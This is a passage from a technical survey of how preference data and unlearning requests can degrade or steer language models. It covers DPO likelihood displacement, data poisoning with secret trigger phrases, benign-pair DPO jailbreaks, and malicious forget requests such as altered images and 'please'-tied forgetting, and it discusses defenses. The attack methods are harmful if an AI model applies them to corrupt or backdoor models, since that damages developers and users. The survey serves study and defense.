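To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a measure they call the *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden states as it processes the chosen answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

A high score means the rejected answer's states point the same way as the chosen answer's and are at least as large. Applying the same formula to the token vectors above gives 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 for No and Never, which is how much No's score fell with each unit of movement. For No and Yes it gives −1 − 1 = −2, so training on that pair raises No's score.

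The CHES score simplifies a longer equation for how quickly the chosen answer's log probability changes. That equation weights every pair of tokens, and Razin and colleagues set all the weights to 1 because they are mostly positive in practice. To test this simplification, they sorted a public preference dataset by CHES score and ran DPO separately on five groups of 512 pairs. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a measure suggested in earlier work, didn't predict displacement.

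Long rejected answers tend to get high scores because they add more terms to the sum, so Razin and colleagues adjusted the score for length on the refusal data. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. The filter takes little compute, but it throws away at least 85% of the data.

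The usual alternative is to add a supervised term to the loss, which rewards the model for making the chosen answer more likely. This is a trusted anchor if the chosen answers are good. It also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering increased refusals more. One reason may be that some chosen answers were harmful. When both answers complied with an unsafe request, the supervised term still made the model more likely to give the chosen one.

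### When the rejected answer was already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a second way for the chosen answer to lose, which depends on how likely the rejected answer is at the start. Suppose a model gives four possible answers probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%. Pushing one of them down lowers its score and raises the score of every other answer in proportion to its current probability. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are:

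| Answer pushed down | First answer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| Fourth | 89.0% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| First | 74.3% | 19.8% | 4.7% | 1.1% |

When training pushes down the most likely answer, all the others become more likely. Pushing down the least likely of the four lowers its probability by less than a percentage point, but the top answer gains nine points because the second and third answers also become less likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. Training against the fourth answer therefore makes the second less likely, even if the second is the one the trainer wants.

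Gradient ascent on unwanted data, used in machine unlearning, lowers the probability of answers in this way with nothing to offset it. DPO lowers the rejected answer's probability but also raises the chosen answer's. If both answers were single tokens and the model could adjust each token's score separately, the increase would cancel the squeezing exactly. In longer answers, the two changes act on different stretches of text, so they cancel only partly.

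Ren and Sutherland trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked many kinds of answers, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected ones. All of these became less likely during DPO. But the text formed by taking the model's most likely token at each step became more likely, and its average log probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Nobody had marked that text as good. It reflects what the model was already likely to write, and they suggest this is why models sometimes start to repeat phrases after such training.

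The two explanations apply to different cases. Squeezing is worst when the rejected answers come from another model or a person, because the learner would rarely write such answers itself. In Razin and colleagues' test, the chatbots wrote the refusals themselves, so the refusals were fairly likely answers and similarity is the better explanation.

### Later tests and repairs

Researchers are still working on displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a "critical issue" for DPO and similar methods, and treats pairs of near-identical answers as noisy hints instead of training directly on them.

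Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, compared several fixes on a 410-million-parameter model. The table shows how log probabilities changed during training. The gap is the chosen answer's log probability minus the rejected answer's.

| Method | Change in gap | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after training on both answers | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
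| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

A change of −11.9 makes a whole answer about 150,000 times less likely. For a 100-token answer, that makes each token about 11% less likely on average. Standard DPO and DPO-Shift look like the best methods in the table if judged only by the gap, but they did the most damage to unrelated answers.

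Ren and Sutherland had proposed the method in the second row, which first trains the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO begins. In their own test, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to ordinary DPO's in 69% of comparisons after four passes, and Claude did in 60%. In Mouiche and Bahi's figures, there was less damage to unrelated answers, but the chosen answers lost as much as before.

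DPO-Shift weakens the push against all rejected answers on a fixed schedule, which barely helped. The more successful repairs limit how far training can go. IPO and Cal-DPO train toward a fixed target instead of an ever larger gap between chosen and rejected answers. Gate-DPO, Mouiche and Bahi's method, weakens the push against a rejected answer once that answer has become very unlikely. When they combined it with DPO-Shift or IPO, it also reversed the fall in the probability of chosen answers.

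*SLIME* (2026) adds a reward for the chosen answer's own probability and a penalty for making any token of the rejected answer extremely unlikely. The penalty is there because rejected answers are often fluent and partly right. *SquaredPO*, which Pipano and colleagues derived from their proof, strengthens the pull back to the reference model as an answer becomes less likely. It performed about as well as DPO and reduced displacement.

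A milder form of the problem affects newer training methods too. Many reasoning models learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model makes several attempts at a problem and training favors the attempts that score above average. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that correct solutions sometimes became only slightly more likely, or even less likely, after a training step. This happened because training penalized every token in wrong attempts that were almost right, including the steps they shared with correct solutions. Reducing the penalty on the shared steps improved results on math problems for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

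*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools. It finds that two kinds of wrong answers make the problem worse, those to which the model gave a low probability and those that resemble right answers. Ren and Sutherland, and separately Razin and colleagues, had found the same two causes in DPO.

Rejected answers are still useful. When Deng and colleagues removed all penalties for wrong attempts, average math performance fell by 1.3%. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that pushing away from rejected answers may be part of why DPO generalizes better than training on good answers alone. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so the displacement in that setting is probably often benign.

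### A demonstrator who picks only the rejected answers

All the displacement described so far was accidental. Could someone cause it on purpose by supplying only the rejected answers? Both models and people sometimes have the opportunity to try. One small model wrote all the rejected reasoning in the dataset used for Instella-MoE. A tester who gets a chatbot to say something harmful supplies a rejected answer if the developer pairs that response with a refusal as the preferred answer.

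In the two-dimensional example, the choice of rejected answer decides the outcome. Suppose the trainer's preferred answer is always No, and the demonstrator supplies Yes as the rejected answer instead of Never. The hidden state then moves along (2, 0). The table compares the two choices once each has reduced the loss to 0.56.

| Rejected answer | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 49.5% | 1.0% | 49.5% |
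| Yes | 67.0% | 32.9% | 0.07% |

When "No" is the preferred answer, training makes it less likely whether the rejected answer is "Yes" or "Never". If "Yes" is rejected, the probability shifts to "Never", which means almost the same as "No", but if "Never" is rejected, it shifts to "Yes". Both labels are defensible, since someone could reasonably prefer a plain "No" to "Never". The second pair therefore poisons the model even though it is correctly labeled.

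Aiming it at a real model would be harder, because the demonstrator would need to know how the model represents both answers or have a similar model to experiment on. Razin and colleagues could calculate which single tokens would gain probability, but found it difficult to say in general what kinds of longer answers would. Squeezing gives the demonstrator even less choice, because the probability goes to whatever the model already favors. A demonstrator who supplies terrible rejected answers might therefore damage a model without being able to steer it.

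Refusals are easier to steer because a chatbot that doesn't refuse will usually comply. A demonstrator who makes refusals less likely can therefore predict fairly well what the model will do instead, as in the maze with only two halls. When Razin and colleagues trained only on the pairs in which both answers were refusals, refusal rates fell about as much as with the full data. The chatbot itself had generated the rejected refusals, without any intent to steer the training.

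The harm could also spread beyond the prompts the demonstrator supplies. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair changes the probability of similar answers in other pairs, and suggested that this spillover is one cause of displacement. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, traced squeezing to rejected answers that were too easy to tell from the chosen ones. A careless supplier who fills a dataset with obviously bad answers could cause this damage by accident.

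No one seems to have published a test of steering a model by choosing only the rejected answers. The accidental results show that rejected answers can do a lot of harm, but not how precisely someone could direct that harm.

### Choosing among real pairs

The closest test of steering by selection let the demonstrator choose whole pairs from an existing dataset. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) selected which pairs to keep from ordinary preference data, without changing the answers or labels. Models trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish although the data contained no Spanish, favored a particular animal, or took on the persona of an evil ruler.

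This happens because almost every pair nudges a model slightly toward or away from any given behavior, even when the pair and the behavior seem unrelated. Suppose each of 10,000 pairs moves the model by 0.01 either way. If the directions are random, the total shift will typically be around 1. If someone keeps only the 5,000 or so pairs that push the same way, it will be about 50. No single pair looks suspicious. The same selection worked on models from different families.

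*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed that training on pairs selected this way strengthened the intended trait more than training on randomly chosen pairs. It also presents a way to detect the selection by searching for a written instruction that captures what a model learns from the data. The instructions the search found reflected the hidden trait.

Someone who supplies only rejected answers has fewer options than this, because the developer decides which chosen answer goes with each one. It isn't known how much of the effect would remain.

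### Attackers who control labels or whole pairs

Most research on poisoned preference data assumes a more powerful attacker. These attackers aim to make the model misbehave, whereas annotators who misreport their preferences are trying to get the model they want.

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who swap the chosen and rejected labels. Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to make a model behave harmfully whenever a secret trigger phrase appeared. In earlier work on the older method, which uses a separate reward model, this took about 4%. Attacks without a trigger needed far more poisoned data. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models against attackers who edit chosen answers or swap labels, and found that larger models weren't inherently safer.

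An attacker who controls both the chosen and rejected answers can weaken a model's refusals without any harmful preference data. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) did this to several commercial models in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, and the result depended more on the rejected answers than on how the chosen ones were written. In theory, attackers who can add whole pairs can also push DPO toward a policy they choose, and *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) derives bounds on how many pairs this takes.

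Some of the measured effects are modest. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studied poisoning through ordinary user feedback and reports an effect in 5% of open-ended answers when a tenth of the pairs were poisoned. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models learned to rank the attacker's answer higher in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. DPO teaches a model to rank two given answers, and the model may rarely write either of them.

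### What a trainer could check

The simplest check is to record the probability of the chosen answers as well as the gap, which adds almost no work because DPO already computes both. In the refusal test, this would have warned the trainer that the chosen answers were becoming less likely. An average could still miss a problem confined to one topic, so it is better to look at the pairs whose chosen answers lost the most probability. The trainer also has to read what the model now writes, because a falling probability doesn't show whether the displacement is benign.

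Filtering by CHES would remove pairs like No and Never, but it might miss the terrible answers that cause squeezing, since these usually look nothing like the chosen ones. Gate-DPO is designed for those answers, so combining the two methods might cover both causes. But nobody seems to have tested either method against a demonstrator who knows about it and picks answers to get around it.

A developer could also have its own model write the rejected answers instead of accepting them from outsiders. That would remove the hostile demonstrator but not the displacement, since the model that lost more than half its refusals had itself written both answers in every pair.

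## Requests to make a model forget chosen data

The most reliable way to make a model forget chosen data is to retrain it from scratch without it. Retraining a large model costs too much, and it requires the provider to keep a copy of the whole training set. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get nearly the same result by adjusting the finished model.

A person knows which facts about them are private, and a publisher knows which books it owns, but the model's provider often can't tell what the model has memorized. So in most designs, whoever makes the request also submits the *forget set*, the material to remove.

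The basic method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training moves the model's parameters in small steps that lower its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the training data. Gradient ascent takes steps that raise the loss on the forget set:

new parameters = old parameters + η · g_forget.

Here g_forget is the gradient, the direction in which the forget set's loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. The formula doesn't specify what the model should do instead. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) warns that the method is prone to "excessive unlearning", which damages the rest of the model. Most variants therefore add a *retain set* of data worth keeping and keep the loss on it low, or penalize the model for drifting from its original answers.

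Fulfilling these requests means training a model away from examples that someone else picked, with the retain set as the trusted anchor. But forget sets mostly contain things the model does well, such as correct facts, so this training removes abilities instead of bad habits.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, estimate how much one step harms any other data:

increase in loss on the other data ≈ η · (g_forget · g_other).

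The product in brackets is large when the two gradients point in the same direction, so a hostile requester wants a forget set whose gradient aligns with that of the knowledge they want to damage.

### Ten images that ruin a classifier

Research on unlearning usually assumes that every request concerns real training data. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023) describes a user who asks a classifier to forget 100 samples of one category after blending information about another category into them, so that the classifier gets worse at recognizing the second category.

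Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, showed how severe the damage could be. They attacked classifiers for two public image collections, CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and the much larger ImageNet. The attacker starts with 10 to 100 real training images and knows which unlearning method the provider uses. An attacker with full access to the model then repeats three steps:

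1. Simulate unlearning the images.
2. Measure the resulting loss on the images the model should retain.
3. Calculate how each pixel affects that loss, and change the pixels slightly to raise it.

The altered images look almost the same as the originals. After an honest request, the CIFAR-10 model classified about 88% of test images correctly. After the attack, its accuracy fell to 3.6%, below the 10% that random guessing would achieve. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 0.4%. These are the worst results across several forget sets and attack settings. On average, ten images lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on retained images by 91 percentage points. On ImageNet, ten images lowered it by 32 points and fifty lowered it by 95.

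For attackers who can only query the model, the paper reports accuracies of 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure conflicts with the paper's own table, where the largest drop on test images is 38 points, which would leave accuracy near 50%. The attack also requires more access than ordinary queries provide, because each query must return the loss after a trial run of unlearning. It may need thousands of these runs, which no sensible provider would perform for a stranger.

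An attacker could instead prepare the images on a similar model. Huang and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 model they had trained themselves. Ten images lowered the target model's accuracy on retained data by 48 points on average, but 100 images lowered it by only 4.

An attacker can also steer the model, rather than just break it, by choosing which category to damage. With full access, the researchers sharply reduced accuracy on one category while the others lost less than 10 points.

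Adding a retain set to the training barely helped, and the largest drops stayed between 89 and 97 points. One likely reason is that unlearning 100 images or fewer took a single step. Before that step, the model is still identical to the original, so a penalty for drifting from the original has zero gradient and can't affect training until the second step.

### How small changes add up

Huang and colleagues also proved that, for a linear model, a similar attack can defeat an unlearning method that handles honest requests perfectly. A linear model scores an image by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding the results.

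Suppose such a model learns to recognize cats from 10,000 pictures, each with one lit pixel in a different place. It learns by adding the pictures together, which gives every pixel a weight of 1. The model labels a picture "cat" if its score is above zero, and every training picture scores 1.

To forget a picture, the model subtracts it from the weights. A request with an unaltered picture sets one weight to 0 and doesn't change the other pictures' scores, which is the same result as retraining without that picture. If an attacker brightens every pixel of each submitted picture by 0.005, each request also lowers all the other weights by 0.005. After 201 such requests, covering about 2% of the training set, the pictures that nobody asked to remove score 1 − 1.005 = −0.005, and the model rejects all of them.

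In general, the number of requests needed grows in proportion to √n/ε, where n is the number of training examples and ε is the size of the change to each one. In the example, ε is 0.5 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.005²), so √n/ε is 200. The attacker needs to know the model's weights but not the retained pictures.

The proof doesn't explain how ten images could ruin a neural network. In the experiments, unlearning averaged the gradients over the forget set, so submitting more images didn't make the update larger. Huang and colleagues suspect that in neural networks a tiny change in pixels can cause a large change in the gradient.

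### Checking that a request is genuine

A provider could reject images that weren't in the training set. Huang and colleagues tested six ways to do this. Each compares the submitted image with stored records and rejects it if the distance between them is too great.

| Check | What the provider stores |
|---|---|
| Average, perceptual, difference and wavelet hashing (four checks) | A short code for each image |
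| LPIPS | A neural network's representation of each image |
| Pixel distance | Every training image in full |

Checking requests is difficult because honest people rarely have a perfect copy. For example, they may have resaved a photo as a JPEG, which slightly changes its pixels. The researchers used such copies to represent honest requests and measured how well each check distinguished them from malicious ones. When the attacker could change the images freely, most checks scored above 70% on the AUROC scale, where 50% is guessing. When the attacker kept the changes small, scores often fell well below 50%, because the altered images were closer to the originals than the honest copies were. LPIPS was the best check when changes were unrestricted but the worst when they were small.

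None of the six checks stopped the careful attacker without also turning away many honest people. If a check is no better than guessing, a threshold that stops 90% of attacks also rejects about 90% of legitimate requests, and a check that is worse than guessing usually rejects even more. The more an honest person's copy has been compressed, the more tolerant the threshold has to be to accept it.

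The provider can do better by finding the stored image closest to the one submitted and unlearning that instead. Good-faith requests that submit copies then still work, and altered pixels never reach the model. But the provider has to keep all the training images, and the requester still chooses which ones to submit. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten real images. Unlearning a typical set left the model with an error rate of 3.8% on retained data, but unlearning the worst set left it with 30.9%, a difference due only to which images were selected.

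An attacker can also prepare the training data in advance. Li, Zhu and colleagues describe attacks on federated learning in which "camouflage" samples suppress a backdoor during training. The attacker later asks the provider to forget the camouflage, and the backdoor starts to work. This request concerns real training data, so it would pass all of these checks.

### Tying forgetting to the word "please"

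Huang and colleagues didn't test language models, and text has no equivalent of an invisible change to a pixel. But an attacker can use words that nobody would think suspicious, as Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) did in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* with "please" and "then".

Their attack exploits the fact that an unlearned model often still holds the information but has learned to act ignorant when it recognizes the forgotten material. For example, if a model has unlearned a book called *Watermelon on the Moon* and a user asks who wrote it and where the Eiffel Tower is, the model may fail to answer either question, because the title has become a signal to act ignorant that affects its response to the whole prompt.

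Gradient ascent has no way to limit this signal to the title. For a text, it lowers

Σₜ log p(word t | all the words before it),

and every term depends on all the earlier words, including ordinary ones. If "please" turns up often enough in the forget set, it becomes part of the signal.

Ren and colleagues used TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained models on all of it, then tried to make them forget 5% or 10%. The attacker rephrased about a third of the questions in the forget set, for example by starting them with "Could you please tell me". The added words made up 2.1% of the text. The models were supposed to forget the requested facts, so only the irrelevant added words misled the learner, much as red herrings mislead a learner that builds worm signatures.

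The table gives results for forgetting 10% of the data. The scores measure how much of the correct answer the model reproduced on questions it should still be able to answer. "Gradient difference" is gradient ascent with a retain set, and NPO is a version whose updates shrink as an answer becomes unlikely. The third method trains the model to say it doesn't know.

| Model and method | Ordinary questions, after attack | With "please", honest request | With "please", after attack | With "please", after attack and repair |
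|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient difference | 75% | 68% | 16% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NPO | 77% | 73% | 22% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "I don't know" | 57% | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B, gradient difference | 38% | 41% | 6% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B, NPO | 58% | 56% | 1% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B, "I don't know" | 52% | 44% | 19% | 37% |

A provider who tested only ordinary questions would see nothing wrong. On Llama, scores on those questions were slightly higher after the attack than after an honest request. Even honest requests lowered Llama's score a lot from its original 94%, and a provider who expects such losses has less reason to investigate. Users often say "please", so they would soon notice this particular attack. An attack based on a word that only one profession uses would probably go unnoticed for longer.

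The repair, called *scope-aware unlearning*, adds a third term to the training objective. This term trains the model on prompts that combine a question from the forget set with one from the retain set, and rewards answering the retained question correctly. This teaches the model that a signal to forget in one part of a prompt doesn't apply to the rest. The provider doesn't have to guess which words the attacker chose.

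On Llama this restored nearly all the lost performance, but with gradient difference the model also reproduced 20% of the material it should have forgotten, up from 1%. The repair was weaker on Mistral, where it also lowered NPO's score on ordinary questions from 58% to 44%.

Two defenses from research on data poisoning did worse. Further training on clean data brought back some of the forgotten facts. Removing the forget examples with the highest loss left scores on questions containing "please" at 34% for Llama and 18% for Mistral.

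### Wrong answers with convincing reasons

Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, which should make a damaged model easier to spot. In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to corrupt both the steps and the answer.

They first wrote the output they wanted, a wrong answer with reasoning to support it. They then calculated which way the model's parameters would have to move to make that output more likely, and scored every training example by how far unlearning it would push the model in that direction. The attacker asks the provider to make the model forget the highest-scoring examples. Aden-Ali and colleagues selected preference pairs on a similar principle.

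In the main test, the model had to label short texts as positive or negative. In one example, the attacked model labeled a negative text as positive, citing words such as "superior" in its reasoning. An attack counted as successful only if the answer was wrong and another AI model judged that the reasoning supported that answer. With 5% of the training data forgotten, the attack succeeded up to three times as often as the random baseline.

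That result came from a stronger version of the attack, which adds a string of 20 tokens to each submitted example. Selecting unaltered examples worked less well, though still better than chance. The researchers also prepared the attack using a different model and a collection of tweets, and it still transferred to models and training data the attacker hadn't seen.

Labeling texts as positive or negative is an easy case for steering because there are only two answers, as in the maze with two halls. The attacker must also control a large share of the forgotten data. A single user is unlikely to own 5% of a training set, although a large publisher might own that much of a specialized one.

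### What carries over from images

Image classifiers and language models share the same basic weakness, because in both cases the provider takes a step that the requester has shaped, and the usual retain set fails to contain the damage. But the most extreme results come from image classifiers, and no one in these studies ruined a language model with ten examples. Ren and colleagues' attacker altered requests covering 5% or 10% of a small dataset, and the damage appeared mainly when their chosen word was present.

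Verification may also work differently for text. People can copy text exactly, so a provider could require an exact match without rejecting everyone who has re-saved a file. But this wouldn't help someone who wants the model to forget a fact that appears in many wordings, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who owns the text and wrote "please" into it before the provider collected it.

All these experiments used research models. Huang and colleagues considered the immediate risk low because few providers had deployed unlearning.

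### Bad requests without an attacker

Honest requesters can't see what a model has memorized, so they ask for too little or too much. Kim and colleagues tested both errors on 20 of TOFU's invented authors. The model had learned ten facts about each author, and the request named five of them. A second version of the request added five facts the model had never seen. The table shows the average probability the model gave to correct answers after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

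| Facts | Before | Request for five known facts | Request with five unknown facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 99.5% | 31% | 29% |
| Known but not requested | 99.6% | 62% | 38% |
| About other authors | 99.5% | 66% | 41% |

The model forgot the facts left out of the request about as much as it forgot facts about unrelated authors, so making it forget one private detail evidently doesn't make it forget another. Adding unknown facts hardly improved the forgetting and did much more damage elsewhere, although the model's written answers about other authors got only a little worse.

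The formula for one step's harm explains why. The gradient for a memorized fact is mostly specific to that fact and overlaps little with the model's other knowledge. If the model never knew the fact, there is no memory to erase, and the gradient overlaps broadly with everything the model does know. A hostile requester could exploit this by padding a request with invented facts. Preference training has a similar problem with rejected answers that were already unlikely.

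Each request can also make a model less useful, and these losses compound. If each request reduced usefulness by 3%, 20 requests would leave only 54% of it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, notes that the reduction is often much larger than 3% and that users will probably submit far more than 20 requests.

*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that a Llama model's accuracy declined rapidly within 25 successive requests to forget data under plain gradient ascent. When requests overlap in wording, each one lowers the probability of the same common words, until the model can hardly use them. An attacker could cause this deliberately by sending the provider many requests.

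Their system filters out passages that closely resemble earlier requests. A filter based only on similarity would ignore a request to forget "My name is Bob" after one to forget "My name is Alice", even though the sentences are about different people. The system therefore also checks whether removing the passage would noticeably change the model's loss on the request, and keeps the passage if it would.

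### Letting the provider write the forget set

If the material that requesters submit is the problem, the provider could ask for only a name. In MAGE, built by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the requester supplies a name and perhaps a one-line description. The provider asks the model about that person many times and keeps the people, works and events that come up repeatedly. It then asks about each of those, links them in a graph, and has the model write questions and answers from the links. The provider also produces a *neighbor set*, which contains questions about related people whom the model should still know about.

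Requesters no longer control the wording, so they cannot add "please" or a string of odd tokens. A name is also easier to check than a large file.

The provider can still build a bad forget set. Kim and colleagues found that when a language model simply listed facts about the authors in the TOFU benchmark, 91% of those facts weren't in the target model's training data. Their method, CONFS, questions the target model, breaks its answers into single facts, and discards those the model doesn't repeat consistently. CONFS reduced the share to 54% and the rise in loss on retained data from 3.53 to 0.11.

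MAGE's results on real celebrities show that it is still difficult to remove a target from a model without damaging its other knowledge. NPO lowered the model's score on questions about the target from 68% to 33%, but also lowered its score on related knowledge from 69% to 40% and its score on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, from 41% to 17%. Gradient ascent with a retain set did less damage to related knowledge than NPO, leaving that score at 58%, but it also removed less of the target, leaving that score at 49%.

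The requester still chooses which name the model should forget. A provider can ask for proof of identity, which would stop someone from erasing a competitor directly. But the proxy attack that Li, Zhu and colleagues describe harms one entity through requests about others, and it requires no access to the training data or the model's internals. In MAGE's example, the target is Taylor Swift and one of the neighbors is Ed Sheeran. If the neighbor set protects Sheeran poorly, a valid request about Swift could make the model less reliable about him.

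The provider would have to test specifically for that damage, because general tests may miss it. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* found that unlearned models lose harmless knowledge that standard benchmarks don't cover. It proposes generating test questions about topics close to the forgotten material and about broader ones. This is easier for a provider that builds its own forget sets, because it already has a list of closely related topics to test.

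## Annotators who misreport to get the model they want

Suppose a company pays annotators to mark chatbot answers as good or bad, and one of them wants the chatbot to favor a political party. That annotator picks whichever label will help produce the chatbot they want, even if the label is false. This is a game with two moves. The demonstrator commits to some data D, and the learner's training method turns the data into a policy L(D). A demonstrator who can predict L chooses D to make

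U(L(D))

as large as possible, where U measures how much the demonstrator likes the resulting policy.

### Changing an agent's rewards to change its policy

An early version of this game used rewards instead of examples. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives the example of parents who want their child to come home after school instead of going to the park. The parents can't control the child's route, but they can offer more television time at home. In general, an agent has its own reward R(s) for each state s, and an interested party adds a nonnegative incentive Δ(s) within a budget. The agent then follows the best policy for R + Δ.

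If the party knows the agent's rewards and wants a specific policy, it can quickly compute suitable incentives with a linear program (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, 2009). Finding the best policy the party can induce with a limited budget of incentives is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Zhang and Parkes proved this with an agent that walks past a row of items and dislikes carrying each one in proportion to its weight. The party must offer incentives in proportion to the weight of each item it wants carried, so spending the budget well means solving the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit.

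If the party doesn't know the agent's rewards, it can guess them, offer incentives that would work if the guess were right, and watch what the agent does. An unexpected response rules out that guess and many others. In simulations with up to 20 states and 5 actions, the party needed only a few rounds. A demonstrator who can't predict how a learner will respond could try a similar approach by submitting examples, waiting for the next version of the model, and adjusting the examples.

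*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies a designer who wants to change an agent's rewards as little as possible while making it avoid certain actions. Suppose a forbidden action earns 10 and an allowed one earns 6, and the designer wants the allowed action to earn at least 1 more than the forbidden one. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squared changes, lowers the forbidden action's reward to 7.5 and raises the allowed one's to 8.5.

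Finding the smallest change that makes the learner avoid the forbidden actions is easy when actions don't affect later states. When they do, finding it even approximately is NP-hard, because the designer has to search an enormous number of policies that avoid those actions for one that a small change can induce. Earlier researchers had found an efficient way to force a single chosen policy, at least under some conditions. Telling a learner what to avoid is therefore harder for the designer to implement than telling it what to do, and it also gives the learner less information.

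### Using examples as incentives

Bad examples can work like these incentives. In the three-route example, the trainer gave the bonus for each route, but the demonstrator's shares determined how large it was. The demonstrator had less freedom than Zhang and Parkes' party, because the shares had to add up to 1 and the behavior still had to look bad.

In preference training, the demonstrator's effort is the number of answer pairs they have to supply. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* looks for the smallest set of added pairs that brings the learner within a distance ε of a target policy. It assumes the attacker knows the whole training setup and can write pairs of answers that differ in any desired way. When the attacker supplies all the data, the number of pairs needed for DPO grows roughly with the square of the distance between the target's parameters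 and the reference model's. The reference model does hold the learner back, since a target twice as far from it takes about four times as many pairs.

When the learner also trains on other people's data, the paper's upper bounds grow in proportion to the amount of that data. The experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* suggest that attackers may need much less. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned votes, not their share. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the attacker's false claims in 73% of two-choice questions, compared with 34% without poison. This is probably because the ordinary votes were about other subjects and so did little to counter the attack.

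### What one annotator can gain by lying

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze annotators who control only the labels. The developer gives each of k labelers a fixed set of answer pairs. Labeler i values an answer at

rᵢ = θᵢ · φ,

where φ lists the answer's features, such as its length or politeness, and θᵢ lists how much the labeler cares about each one. An honest labeler usually prefers the answer with the higher value, with some randomness. A strategic labeler makes up false weights and labels the pairs as if those were real. The developer wants the policy with the highest average value across labelers.

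A training method is *strategyproof* if no labeler can expect to gain by reporting false weights, whatever the others report. The developer can't detect false weights from the labels alone, because an honest person with different tastes could have given the same labels.

In one of the paper's examples, the first labeler cares only about the first feature and the second labeler only about the second.

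| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0) |
| Value to labeler 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to labeler 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Honest total | **1** | 0.75 |
| Labeler 1's false report | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the false report | 0.5 | **0.75** |

Labeler 1 gets answer B by pretending to dislike the second feature, which they don't actually care about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeler can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad under a method that maximizes total reported value. Their proof uses the following construction. Suppose ten labelers each value answer A at 0.1, while an eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. Answer B also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeler claims to value that feature as strongly as the scale allows, this can just outweigh the other ten. The method then picks B, and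 the total value falls from about 1 to 0.01. This works because the other ten have weak preferences compared with the maximum one person can report.

Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons instead of estimating each person's weights. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites earlier work showing that pooling implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that scores an answer by how many comparisons it wins. Suppose three annotators rank three answers B, A, C from best to worst, and two rank them A, B, C. If everyone compares every pair honestly, B wins 8 comparisons and A wins 7. The two who prefer A can steer the model toward it by presenting B, a good answer, as a bad example. If they falsely mark B as worse than C, B wins only 6 comparisons and A wins overall with 7.

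### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any training method that never rewards labelers for lying will, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average value, where k is the number of labelers. With five labelers, that could mean an average of 0.2 when nearly 1 was possible. They proved this by treating training as an election.

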